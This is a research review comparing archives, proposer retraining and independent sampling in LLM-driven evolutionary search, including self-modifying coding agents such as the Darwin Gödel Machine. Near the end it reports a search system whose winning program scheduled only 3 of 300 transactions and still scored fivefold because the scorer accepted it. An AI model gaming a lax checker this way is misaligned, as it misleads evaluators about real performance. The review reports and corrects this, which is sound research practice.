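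However, a correct score would not necessarily have made the templates more varied. The most likely new entry was the blend of "Rewrite" with implications, since most of the templates in round 1 were versions of it. The two best templates in the prompt would then have been "Rewrite" and this blend, which are more alike than the original pair. The prompt would have included more recent information but covered a narrower set of strategies.

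### Likeness and falling accuracy

The archive run's validation accuracy fell after round 2, as its templates were becoming almost identical. The other runs don't fit the explanation that this lack of variety caused the decline.

| Run | Variety of templates | Validation accuracy, round 2 to round 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With archive | Almost none by the end | 45.1 to 36.5 |
| No archive | Low | 27.9 to 28.7 |
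| Fixed "Rewrite" | One template throughout | 45.6 to 40.7 |
| Fixed "Implications" | One template throughout | 23.9 to 27.4 |

The search without an archive narrowed, but its accuracy did not decline. "Rewrite" had a single template and so could not narrow further, yet its accuracy fell. "Implications" also had a single template, and its accuracy rose slightly. In these runs, low variety did not by itself reduce accuracy, though it can stop a search from finding something better.

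In the archive run, the validation templates from rounds 2 and 4 had the same instruction, word for word, and the same settings except for batch size, which went from two to one. Accuracy still fell by 8.6 points, so a worse instruction can't explain the drop. The smaller batch might have done some damage, because it doubled the number of training steps for a given amount of text. But the researchers had also retrained the model twice between these tests, which could have affected how the model filled in the template or how a copy of it trained on the result.

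Cheong and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of text a template specifies. In their account of "Rewrite", selection favours short, safe paraphrases that leave out facts, and this would also apply to the archive run's paraphrases. A list of implications can be lengthened by adding statements, with less need to reword the key facts. Metaphors and paradoxes preserve so few of those facts that their length hardly matters.

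This would explain why "Rewrite" and the archive run declined while the other two did not. Their main evidence is the average number of characters in the training text, which fits the explanation only loosely:

- In the archive run, the validation text shrank by just 9 per cent between rounds 2 and 4, from 1,545 characters to 1,405, while accuracy fell by about a fifth.
- Without an archive, the text shrank by 27 per cent on the validation passages over the same rounds but grew by 29 per cent on the training passages. Accuracy changed by less than a point on both.
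- The "Rewrite" texts stopped shrinking after round 3, at about 1,820 characters, but accuracy on the validation passages fell by another 2.9 points in the last round.

Other experiments support the idea that more text can help. Zweiger and colleagues gained almost ten points by asking for a long list of implications instead of the ordinary one, but asking for a "very long" list lost about four of those points. *SPA* (2026) varied the number of texts instead, in a version of the task where a model learns 200 passages together. Five generated texts per passage gave 58.2 per cent, and 27 gave a better result. Neither experiment tested whether losing a few hundred characters could explain a decline like that of "Rewrite".

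A character count also doesn't show whether a paraphrase omits a fact or gets it wrong. For each SQuAD question, someone could check whether the training text contains the answer and still states it correctly. If the explanation is right, later rewrites should contain fewer of the answers, but those that remain should be at least as accurate as before. If the text still contains all the answers but the model's accuracy falls, retraining has more likely made the model worse at learning from the text or at answering questions about it.

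## Would proposals grow alike without an archive?

Cheong and colleagues' templates also grew more alike in the search without an archive, where their average cosine similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The archive can't explain that rise, but language models' tendency to repeat themselves might, and so might the training after each round, which can make the models repeat their recent winners.

### The model's own habits

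*Mutation Without Variation* tested whether a language model repeats itself when no score favours repetition. In each chain, the model was asked to change a program, then to change the resulting version, and so on 300 times. The experiment accepted every valid edit, whether or not it improved the program.

The programs steer a simulated agent around a grid. To separate deep changes from shallow ones, the researchers reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the control flow and replaces everything else with placeholders:

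```
program:   IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)
skeleton:  IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)
```

If the agent turns right at a wall instead of left, the program is new but the skeleton is the same.

The main experiment combined 50 wordings of the instruction with three starting programs to make 150 chains of 300 steps each, all run on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In 87 per cent of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93 per cent of its edits returned to a structure that had already appeared. Many chains fell into short cycles. In one chain, the model spent most of the steps alternating between two programs. Others stayed within one small group of programs for dozens of steps, then jumped to another group and got stuck again.

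The programming language allows far more variety. The researchers' baseline was a traditional mutation method that uses no language model and replaces a random part of the program with random code. It averaged about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain.

The wording of the instruction made an enormous difference. The table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four wordings.

| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
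|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |

The last instruction produced about as much variety as random mutation. Many of the 50 wordings asked for small changes, so some of the repetition may come from following the instructions, although 300 small changes in different directions would still add up to a large one. The effect of a wording is also hard to predict. Two instructions that asked for structural changes led to 28 and 124 distinct programs from the same starting point.

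Variety also depended on the model. In a smaller test of seven models, with one chain for each pairing of model and instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. The researchers ran two of the models with and without reasoning, and both produced more varied programs with it. Cheong and colleagues' proposer also reasoned before answering, and its prompt asked for unconventional ideas, so the proposer may have been less repetitive than most of these chains.

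Such habits probably come in part from the later stages of training, which turn a raw language model into an assistant and make its outputs more uniform. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) traces this loss of diversity through successive versions of the Olmo 3 models and attributes it to the models' weights rather than to the format of their written-out reasoning.

The chains show that proposals can become repetitive without scores and without a growing archive. They do not show what happens with no past work in the prompt, because the model always saw its latest program, which was in effect an archive of one entry, chosen for being recent instead of good. The programs were also tiny (one starting program was the single command `MOVE_FORWARD`), and the researchers compared their structure, not their behaviour.

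With no past work in its prompt, a frozen proposer would draw every batch from the same distribution. Its proposals might be very similar, but on average they would be no more similar in round 50 than in round 1. In the search without an archive, the model's existing tendencies can therefore explain how similar the first templates were, but the later increase in similarity must come from training, apart from any effect of chance.

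### Training on the winners

Cheong and colleagues' winner imitation, the fine-tuning after each round, follows a common method called ReST-EM.

For the templates, the fine-tuning minimizes

loss = −Σ *qᵢ* log *pᵢ*

where *qᵢ* is template *i*'s share of the training examples and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model proposes it. The loss is lowest when *pᵢ* = *qᵢ* for every template. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore propose each template exactly as often as it appeared among the examples.

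In an invented example, a round has five templates, and the researchers use each equally often on 50 passages. They keep the top two templates for each passage, which gives 100 training examples of templates.

| Template | Passages where it ranks in the top two | Share of proposals before training (%) | Share of training examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 20 | 15 |
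| D | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| E | 5 | 20 | 5 |

If the templates were equally good, each would reach the top two on about 20 passages. Template A reaches it on 45, so it supplies 45 of the 100 examples. It doesn't have to be much better than the others, because the ranking ignores the size of the margin. A could have beaten the third-placed template by a single percentage point each time.

If the trained model proposes templates in exactly these proportions, the next batch of five will contain A at least twice about three-quarters of the time. Cheong and colleagues kept two winners per passage partly to limit collapse. When all five templates are different, A can take only one of the two places for each passage, and so at most half of the examples. But when a batch contains two or more copies of A, they can take both places.

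Sampling at a low temperature can narrow the proposals further. Cheong and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, their cautious setting, for three of every five templates. This raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/0.6 and then rescales the results to sum to one. If a single token decided between the five templates in the example, A's share would rise from 45 to about 61 per cent.

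A real model will not match the proportions exactly. One round of fine-tuning may move it only part of the way toward them, and the model may also learn to propose templates that merely resemble A. But Cheong and colleagues' templates show a similar pattern. In round 0 of the search without an archive, one of the five templates used the example of photosynthesis as a factory. After one round of training, at least three did. In round 3 the model repeated a round 2 template word for word, with the same fine-tuning settings. The prompt contained no past templates, so the repetition must have come from the weights.

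Cheong and colleagues also blame the narrowing on imitation of winning templates. Counting how often each template won would test this explanation. But they had no run that trained on randomly chosen templates, so training on any of the model's own outputs, winners or not, could also be the cause.

The choice of examples does matter in other settings. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) compares two kinds of training data for competitive programming and story planning. Training on answers chosen to follow different strategies led to better results under repeated sampling than training on correct answers sampled independently, even when independent sampling had found more correct answers.

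### Training with a penalty for repetition

Some researchers train the proposer to keep a search from stalling. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning on open problems in mathematics. In each step, it draws 32 parent programs from a database, and the model writes 16 revisions of each. The training method, GRPO, compares the revisions of the same parent, then makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The model therefore also learns from poor revisions, which winner imitation discards.

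A model trained like this could earn a high reward by copying a strong program it had written before. To prevent this, a revision scores −0.3 if it matches any program in the database, ignoring comments. The database holds up to 10,000 programs and keeps them varied by dividing them into islands, groups that evolve mostly separately, and sorting the programs within each island by features such as complexity.

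The table shows results for a small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Version | Sum of radii |
|---|---|
| Trained proposer, 200 steps | 2.35 |
| Frozen proposer, 200 steps | 2.03 |
| Frozen proposer, 600 steps | 2.10 |
| Trained proposer, database ranked by score alone | 2.05 |

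Training the proposer helped more than tripling the number of steps did. But when Wang and colleagues replaced the database with a simple queue of the highest scorers, the trained proposer did only about as well as the frozen one had with the database. Training seems to have helped only when the population was varied. The comparison has no run of a frozen proposer with the queue, so we can't tell whether the queue is bad for any proposer or especially bad for a trained one.

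Two other controls support this. In the first, every attempt started from the same initial program. Training then did worse than the full system with a frozen proposer, so training could not replace the database. In the second, the model earned the same reward for any properly formatted edit that wasn't a repeat, whatever its score. On a problem where lower is better, discouraging repetition alone did not beat the frozen proposer. It scored 1.678, against 1.677 for the frozen proposer and 1.641 for normal training.

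Training did not always give the higher average. On a problem about matrices, the frozen small model averaged slightly better after 300 steps (0.492) than the trained one did after 100 (0.481). All these figures are scores and don't measure similarity, so a trained proposer could write better programs that are more alike.

### Training on a varied population

Lu, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* that past attempts in the prompt can themselves cause a search to stall. They used Qwen3-8B, the same model Cheong and colleagues used, to write rules for the learning rate of a program that arranges a chip's components. The aim is to keep the estimated wiring short without too much overlap between components.

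With the model frozen, two archive systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, did worse on average than the model answering the task prompt several times. In one OpenEvolve run, the components still overlapped too much, and the model wrongly concluded that the learning rate was falling too slowly. It made the rate fall faster, which stalled the arrangement program and left the overlap in place. The model repeated this error in its reasoning during that run. Without past attempts in the prompt, the best of 64 answers from the same model was a rule that worked.

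Lu and colleagues express the risk with Bayes' rule. For a good program *A*:

P(*A* | task, past attempts) / P(*A* | task) = P(past attempts | task, *A*) / P(past attempts | task)

If the past attempts are full of mistakes that rarely appear alongside a good program, the right-hand side is below 1, and showing those attempts makes *A* less likely. The equation is always true, so it cannot establish how often this happens in practice.

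Their remedy, Population-Curated Policy Optimization (PCPO), trains the model with GRPO on fresh programs at every step. At every second step, it also trains on four stored programs for each chip. It chooses them as follows:

1. It removes programs that fail to run or break the task's rules, and those that differ from others only in comments or layout.
2. It stores a near-duplicate of a good program only if the new version scores clearly higher.
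3. It ranks the rest by score plus structural difference from the model's latest programs, with equal weight on each.
4. It trains on the top four with weights of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, and limits how far the model can move.

This resembles winner imitation, since all four programs become more likely. But a program takes only one of the four places, however often the model has written it. The ranking also works against repetition. Once the model starts to write programs like a stored one, the stored program differs less from the model's latest output and drops in the ranking. In the earlier example, by contrast, A could win more places the more often the model proposed it.

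Lu and colleagues also explain how training on one program could lead to a better one. Suppose training raises a program's log-probability by ε. If the log-probability of a slightly edited version is within δ of the original's both before and after training, then the edited version's log-probability rises by at least ε − 2δ. In their example, ε is 51 and δ is 25, so the edited version is guaranteed a rise of only 1. They see this as a way for a model to move in small steps towards better programs. It could equally describe homogenization, since training on a winner also makes its near copies more likely.

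The table compares PCPO with other methods on four chips, with 64 attempts per chip. It gives the wire length in millions of units, averaged over four runs, and lower is better.

| Method | Proposer | adaptec1 | bigblue1 | superblue1 | superblue7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Frozen | 70.99 | 87.53 | 389.18 | 554.48 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Frozen | 71.10 | 88.29 | 389.18 | 551.10 |
| ThetaEvolve | Trained | 70.68 | 87.83 | 388.79 | 562.56 |
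| GRPO alone | Trained | 70.49 | 87.51 | 388.09 | 551.60 |
| PCPO | Trained | 70.04 | 87.23 | 385.64 | 547.11 |

PCPO was best on all four chips, though by less than 1 per cent each time. GRPO alone, which reuses no stored programs, beat OpenEvolve on every chip. ThetaEvolve did no better than OpenEvolve on average, but 64 attempts were too few for a fair test. Wang and colleagues generated eight times as many programs, 512, in a single step. On four tasks in writing fast code for graphics processors, again with 64 attempts, ThetaEvolve had a better average rank than GRPO alone, and PCPO was again first.

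Lu and colleagues also tested the choice of stored programs by comparing PCPO with a version that replayed random programs and with RePO, a related method that replays only the best. The table gives average ranks over 16 chips, where 1 is the best possible.

| Programs replayed | Rank with one attempt | Rank with the best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best only (RePO) | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Random | 2.2 | 2.5 |
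| Good and different (PCPO) | 1.5 | 1.1 |

PCPO's lead grew with more attempts. Extra attempts help only if they differ from earlier ones, so this fits the idea that PCPO kept the model's proposals more varied. But the evidence is indirect, and RePO differs from PCPO in more than its choice of programs.

### Why training narrowed one search and helped others

Cheong and colleagues' training differed from the other two methods in several ways at once.

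| | Cheong and colleagues | ThetaEvolve | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reproduce the winners | Favour above-average programs and penalize repeats | Favour above-average programs and reinforce selected stored ones |
| Training data | The top two templates for each passage, with repeats | All 512 programs from each step | All fresh programs, plus four stored ones per chip at every second step |
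| Population | Every template stored, but at most four in the prompt and none reused for training | Up to 10,000 programs, kept varied | Up to 512 programs, without near-duplicates unless they score clearly higher |

The inputs differed too. ThetaEvolve trains the model to improve many different parents, so the right answer changes with the prompt. Within a round, Cheong and colleagues paired every winning template with the same prompt, which teaches the model a few fixed answers to one question. They also had only five templates per round, so a few lucky wins could greatly change the next batch.

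They suggest reinforcement learning as a gentler alternative, because it shifts probability towards better outputs without training the model to copy a few winners. Zweiger and colleagues had tried it for SEAL and found the training unstable. The results from ThetaEvolve and PCPO make the suggestion more plausible, but neither group compared its method with imitating winners on the same task.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

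Cheong and colleagues' two searches both trained the proposer, so they can't separate the effect of the archive on the model from its effect on the training. A fuller experiment would measure similarity in these comparisons, with several runs of each:

| Comparison | Effect it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Different frozen models, no archive | The model's own habits |
| Frozen proposer, with and without an archive | The archive |
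| No archive, trained and frozen proposer | The training |
| Training on winners and on randomly chosen templates | The selection of winners |
| Training on each winner once and as often as it wins | Repeated examples |

The archive and the training may also reinforce each other. If *S* is the similarity in the final round, the size of this effect is

(*S* trained with archive − *S* trained without) − (*S* frozen with archive − *S* frozen without)

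Cheong and colleagues' results give a cosine difference of about 0.10 for the first bracket. The only figure for the second is the difference of about 0.02 in round 0, before any of the proposer's own attempts had entered the prompt.

Some of these tests would take little compute. A frozen proposer without an archive doesn't use scores, so researchers could sample a few hundred templates from the original prompt and compare them without fine-tuning anything. To test the effect of selecting winners, they could reuse the scored templates from round 0, train one copy of the proposer on the winners and another on all five templates equally, and compare what the two copies propose next.

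## Do archives help other self-improving systems?

Cheong and colleagues kept retraining their proposer, so the effect of their archive is hard to isolate. Other researchers have tested archives with frozen models, and their results seem to conflict. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, made almost no progress without its archive. But in El and colleagues' experiment, the proposer did worse when its prompt contained every earlier design than when it contained none of the new ones.

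### How the Darwin Gödel Machine uses its archive

In theory, a Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used tests instead. They started with one simple agent, which consisted of a frozen model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The search ran for 80 iterations:

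1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, then suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more.
5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, whatever its score.

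The draw in step 1 gives each agent a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks that the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Some examples:

| Tasks solved (%) | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.500 |
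| 50 | 9 | 0.050 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.047 |

A new agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a new agent that solves a fifth of them. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two have nearly the same chance.

The archive serves only as a pool of parents. The prompt in step 2 gives o1 one parent at a time and no other agents from the archive.

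### Why weak agents are worth keeping

Two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Each had a later descendant that outscored every earlier agent. A search that always modified the current best agent would have abandoned those branches.

A weak score may reflect a bad implementation of a good idea. In *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, Li, Li and Li (2026) point to two agents from the same search that both gained tools for more precise editing, one scoring 23.3 per cent and the other 40.5 per cent. If the archive keeps the agents that came before a failed attempt, the search can try the idea again.

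A change can also make an agent better at modifying code without immediately helping it solve more tasks. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* describes a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement, and proposes estimating that potential from the scores of the agent's descendants. This measure only works once an agent has descendants, so the search has to let some unpromising agents produce them before it can judge those agents.

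### Scores with and without the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested their system on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested three reduced versions.

| Version | Which agent gets modified | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by weighted draw | 50.0 | 38.0 |
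| Greedy | The best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed modifier | Any agent in the archive, but the starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | The latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system beat the version without an archive by 27 points on SWE-bench. But the version without an archive is a weak baseline, because it must continue from its latest working agent even if the last change made that agent much worse. Most of the gain required keeping only the best agent. The greedy version, which can return to its best agent, recovered about 17 of the 27 points, and drawing on the rest of the archive added the other 10. On Polyglot, the corresponding gains were 16 and 8 points.

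The 8 points on Polyglot amount to four tasks out of fifty, so chance could have affected the result. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times there and averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3, but they give only one figure for each reduced version.

The archive also seemed to help the search produce working agents. On SWE-bench, 51.3 per cent of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 per cent without the archive. But the share was also 32.5 per cent in the version that had an archive and a fixed modifier, so the archive apparently raised the share only when agents could also get better at modifying code.

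All versions ran for 80 iterations, but a SWE-bench run of the full system cost about $22,000, while the runs without an archive or with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000 each. Some of this difference probably comes from testing, because an agent that can't edit code drops out after ten tasks, whereas a full evaluation on 60 tasks costs about $350. Nobody tested what the cheaper versions would have achieved with another $12,000.

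Similar systems have since scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7 and 78.3 per cent on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. These systems used different models, so the scores are weak evidence about the value of an archive.

### The same test outside programming

Jenny Zhang also led a follow-up, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which extended the system to other kinds of task. It combined the part that solves tasks and the part that makes modifications into one program, which could rewrite both. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot to raise its body as high as possible.

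The table gives the median test score of five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Archive, fixed modifier | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |

This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because every version ran five times. The intervals for the full system and the version without an archive do not overlap on either task, though they nearly do on robot training.

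In paper review, the starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The median score without an archive was also zero, so in at least three of those five runs, even the best agent gave no usable answers. Those runs failed at a simple first step, so they provide little evidence about whether an archive helps an agent judge papers better.

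The archive in this system supplies parents, and the modifying part can also use it to look up earlier agents and their results. During the search, the modifying part wrote itself a program for tracking scores and a file of notes. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 had been the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 had been better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. In another, it wrote that a recent change had gone too far. These notes on the best and worst attempts are much like the archive prompt in the Carnegie Mellon study, except that the agent decided what to write down and when to update it.

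Zhang and colleagues believe that such notes helped, but they didn't test the notes separately. They found that a modifying part from earlier runs was useful on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. When they kept it fixed and combined it with the simple starting agent, the test score rose by 0.620 within 50 iterations. With the original modifying part, the median improvement was zero. The notes and score tracking are plausible reasons for the difference, but the transferred code also contained other changes.

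### When the prompt shows every earlier design

Hu, Lu and Clune introduced Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS) in 2024. In ADAS, a language model writes small agents as programs, and the prompt for each new agent contains an archive of all the earlier agents and their scores.

El and colleagues compared this full-history prompt with one showing the starting seven designs and another showing the best seven. The starting designs were well-known methods, such as reasoning step by step, taking a majority vote over several answers, and having copies of a model debate each other. GPT-4o wrote 30 new designs per run, and the designs used the weaker GPT-3.5.

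The table shows how the best design from each search did on held-out questions, averaged over three runs. The last row gives the average on the training questions, which were used to choose the best design.

| Question set | Best starting design | All designs in prompt | Starting seven | Best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
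| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average, held-out questions | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |
| Average, training questions | – | 55.0 | 60.0 | 60.3 |

The starting seven beat the full history on all four sets, in both training and testing, but the size of the advantage is less certain. Nearly three-quarters of the gap in the averages comes from MGSM, and on the other three sets the held-out difference was between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The MGSM results were also noisy. With the starting seven, the training score had a standard deviation of 10.5 points across the three runs.

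Using the full history hurt the average score of each run's 15 best designs more than it hurt the single best design. Those 15 averaged 44.0 on the training questions with the full history, 51.2 with the starting seven and 53.1 with the best seven.

It also cost more, because new designs became steadily more expensive to write as the prompt grew, and the resulting designs were more expensive to use.

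By the thirtieth round, the full-history prompt held 36 designs, so it differed from the other prompts in length as well as in quality. Testing a prompt with seven designs drawn at random from the whole history would help separate the effects of length and quality. If it did as well as the prompt with the best seven, the full-history prompt's problem would be mostly its length.

The starting-seven prompt always shows seven sound and quite different human ideas. Its success is good evidence against adding the model's own attempts to such a prompt, but it does not show that a proposer does best with no past strategies at all. It also suggests that an unchanging prompt is not necessarily harmful. The frozen prompt in the Carnegie Mellon study held only two good strategies.

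### Which designs were most alike?

El and colleagues represented each design by its scores on the training questions and measured similarity as the cosine between these lists. If every answer is either right or wrong, the formula is

similarity = (questions both get right) / √(questions the first gets right × questions the second gets right)

The bias towards high scorers follows from this formula. Suppose two designs each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will share about 49 correct answers, which gives a similarity of 49/70 = 0.70. Two designs that each answer 30 correctly, again with unrelated mistakes, will share about 9, which gives a similarity of 9/30 = 0.30. Yet both pairs disagree on about 42 questions.

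By this measure, the designs from the full-history search were generally the least alike and those from the best-seven search the most alike, with those from the starting seven slightly less alike than the best-seven designs. The full-history search also produced the worst designs, so some of its apparent variety comes from low scores. But El and colleagues' second measure showed similar trends, and because it counts disagreements, it would give both pairs in the example the same value.

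But designs can differ because they fail in different ways, and that variety isn't very useful. A more practical measure is coverage, the share of questions that at least one design answered correctly. Each figure below combines the 90 designs from three runs.

| Question set | All designs in prompt (%) | Starting seven (%) | Best seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 96.6 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| MGSM | 89.1 | 95.3 | 93.0 |
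| MMLU | 99.2 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| GPQA | 91.9 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| Average | 94.2 | 95.9 | 94.4 |

The search that ignored its new designs had the highest average coverage, although it led on only two of the four sets. The search that used the full history produced the least similar designs but had the lowest average coverage. These differences are small, and luck inflates all the figures. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, so 90 designs guessing at random would together cover almost every question.

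The comparison between the starting seven and the best seven is the most useful, because their designs scored about equally well. Showing the current best seven made the designs somewhat more alike and brought no clear gain on held-out questions.

### Search against independent sampling

An archive also has to compete with a much simpler method called independent sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Independent sampling needs no memory, and each attempt takes little compute because the prompt stays short.

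Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared it with established search systems on equal budgets. They also tested a method that shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous batch, regardless of score. The last two columns give the number of problems on which each simple method matched or beat the established system.

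| Task | Budget per problem | Established system | Independent sampling | Random earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Heuristics for hard optimization problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Access to some earlier programs was most helpful in the machine-learning competitions. Choosing them by score was often unnecessary, since a random selection did about as well as the more elaborate systems. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so its individual wins and losses there may be due to chance.

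Gideoni and colleagues also tested the design of agents, the task for which Hu and colleagues built ADAS. The agents had to solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. ADAS could evaluate up to 90 designs, ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 and independent sampling 50. All three methods selected agents whose accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent between the validation questions and the test questions. When the researchers evaluated the chosen agents more often, ShinkaEvolve's agent had a 49 per cent chance of beating the one from independent sampling in a single run. All of these agents did worse on the test than asking the model several times and taking the majority answer.

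The cause was noisy scoring. Each evaluation used about a hundred answers, so the highest scorer was often just the luckiest. A remedy that takes little compute is to test every design briefly and then retest the most promising ones. With this procedure, independent sampling found an agent about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

The choice of budget matters too. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of three search systems on five tasks. Each run made 200 proposals with GPT-5 mini. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent programs per task. A search proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), while an independent attempt used between 4,000 and 6,000. Most of the extra tokens come from the prompt, which holds the program to be edited and part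 of the archive. On average, one proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 independent attempts.

The next table shows the best score from search divided by the best score from sampling, so 1.00 means a tie. Each range covers the three systems.

| Task | Equal number of proposals | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast (planning data transfers) | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
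| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling requests to AI models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal token cost, search beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations, narrowly lost one, and won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues emphasize that comparing the methods by number of proposals is unfair, but correcting for this lowered the average ratio of search's score to sampling's only from 1.09 to 1.07. Checking the winning programs made a bigger difference. One system had scored five times as high as sampling on transaction scheduling because its best program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and the scorer accepted this. With such programs removed, the ratio was 1.02.

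These small margins don't hold for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, search beat sampling by 53 to 59 per cent on Cloudcast, where there was almost no difference with GPT-5 mini. The comparison also stopped when the independent programs ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens the searches used. Search was still improving at that point and sampling was barely improving, so a longer comparison might favour search more.

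*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) shows a clearer advantage for evolutionary search over repeated prompting on a practical problem, writing programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. All three versions of the evolutionary search kept improving, while repeated prompting gained little after its first attempts, so giving it extra attempts to compensate for its shorter prompts would probably not have closed the gap.

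Search may need very little memory to get such gains. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method that stores only the best program so far. Hill Sampling asks a frozen model for 64 or 512 edits of that program at a time and keeps the best result. The paper compares this with always editing the original program, using the same number of model responses. Hill Sampling was the strongest method on circle packing and on a problem about overlapping functions, and all methods did about equally well on a problem about sets of numbers. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so differences in prompt length should matter less here than in the comparisons with larger systems.

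None of these studies fully isolates the effect of the archive. When a search system beats independent sampling, the cause may be the parent, the other examples in the prompt or the way the system divides its budget. In their earlier paper, Oved and colleagues found one task on which searches commonly ran for far too many iterations, and the same budget would have been better used to start more searches, each with a fresh archive.

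### A pool of parents and a fixed set of examples

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different uses of an archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many agents but works from one at a time, so its proposer never has to read a long history, and the example in its prompt keeps changing. El and colleagues' full-history prompt gives the proposer the whole history at once, and their best-seven prompt changes only when a new design scores high enough.

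The difference is largest for a mediocre strategy. An agent with a constant 2.4 per cent chance of becoming the parent in each draw has a 62 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in 40 draws. The Carnegie Mellon prompt never included a middle-ranked strategy.

Still, the success of the Darwin Gödel Machine may not carry over to ordinary searches. In that system, the parent agent also writes the child's code. A change that damages an agent's ability to program makes every later change harder, and without an archive the system cannot return to an earlier version. A search for templates or packing programs uses the same model for every proposal, so a bad result can't damage the model unless the system also trains it. This might explain why Gupta and colleagues found no significant benefit from a larger pool of parents in ordinary program search, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored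 8 to 10 points higher than its greedy version.

Keeping only the best strategy is also safer when scores are exact and take little compute. Beck and colleagues could check hundreds of edits per round, and a valid circle packing has an exact score. A coding agent's score on 60 tasks is a rough estimate, so a greedy search may spend many compute-heavy iterations on an agent that scored well by luck. Keeping a wider pool of agents gives some protection against this.

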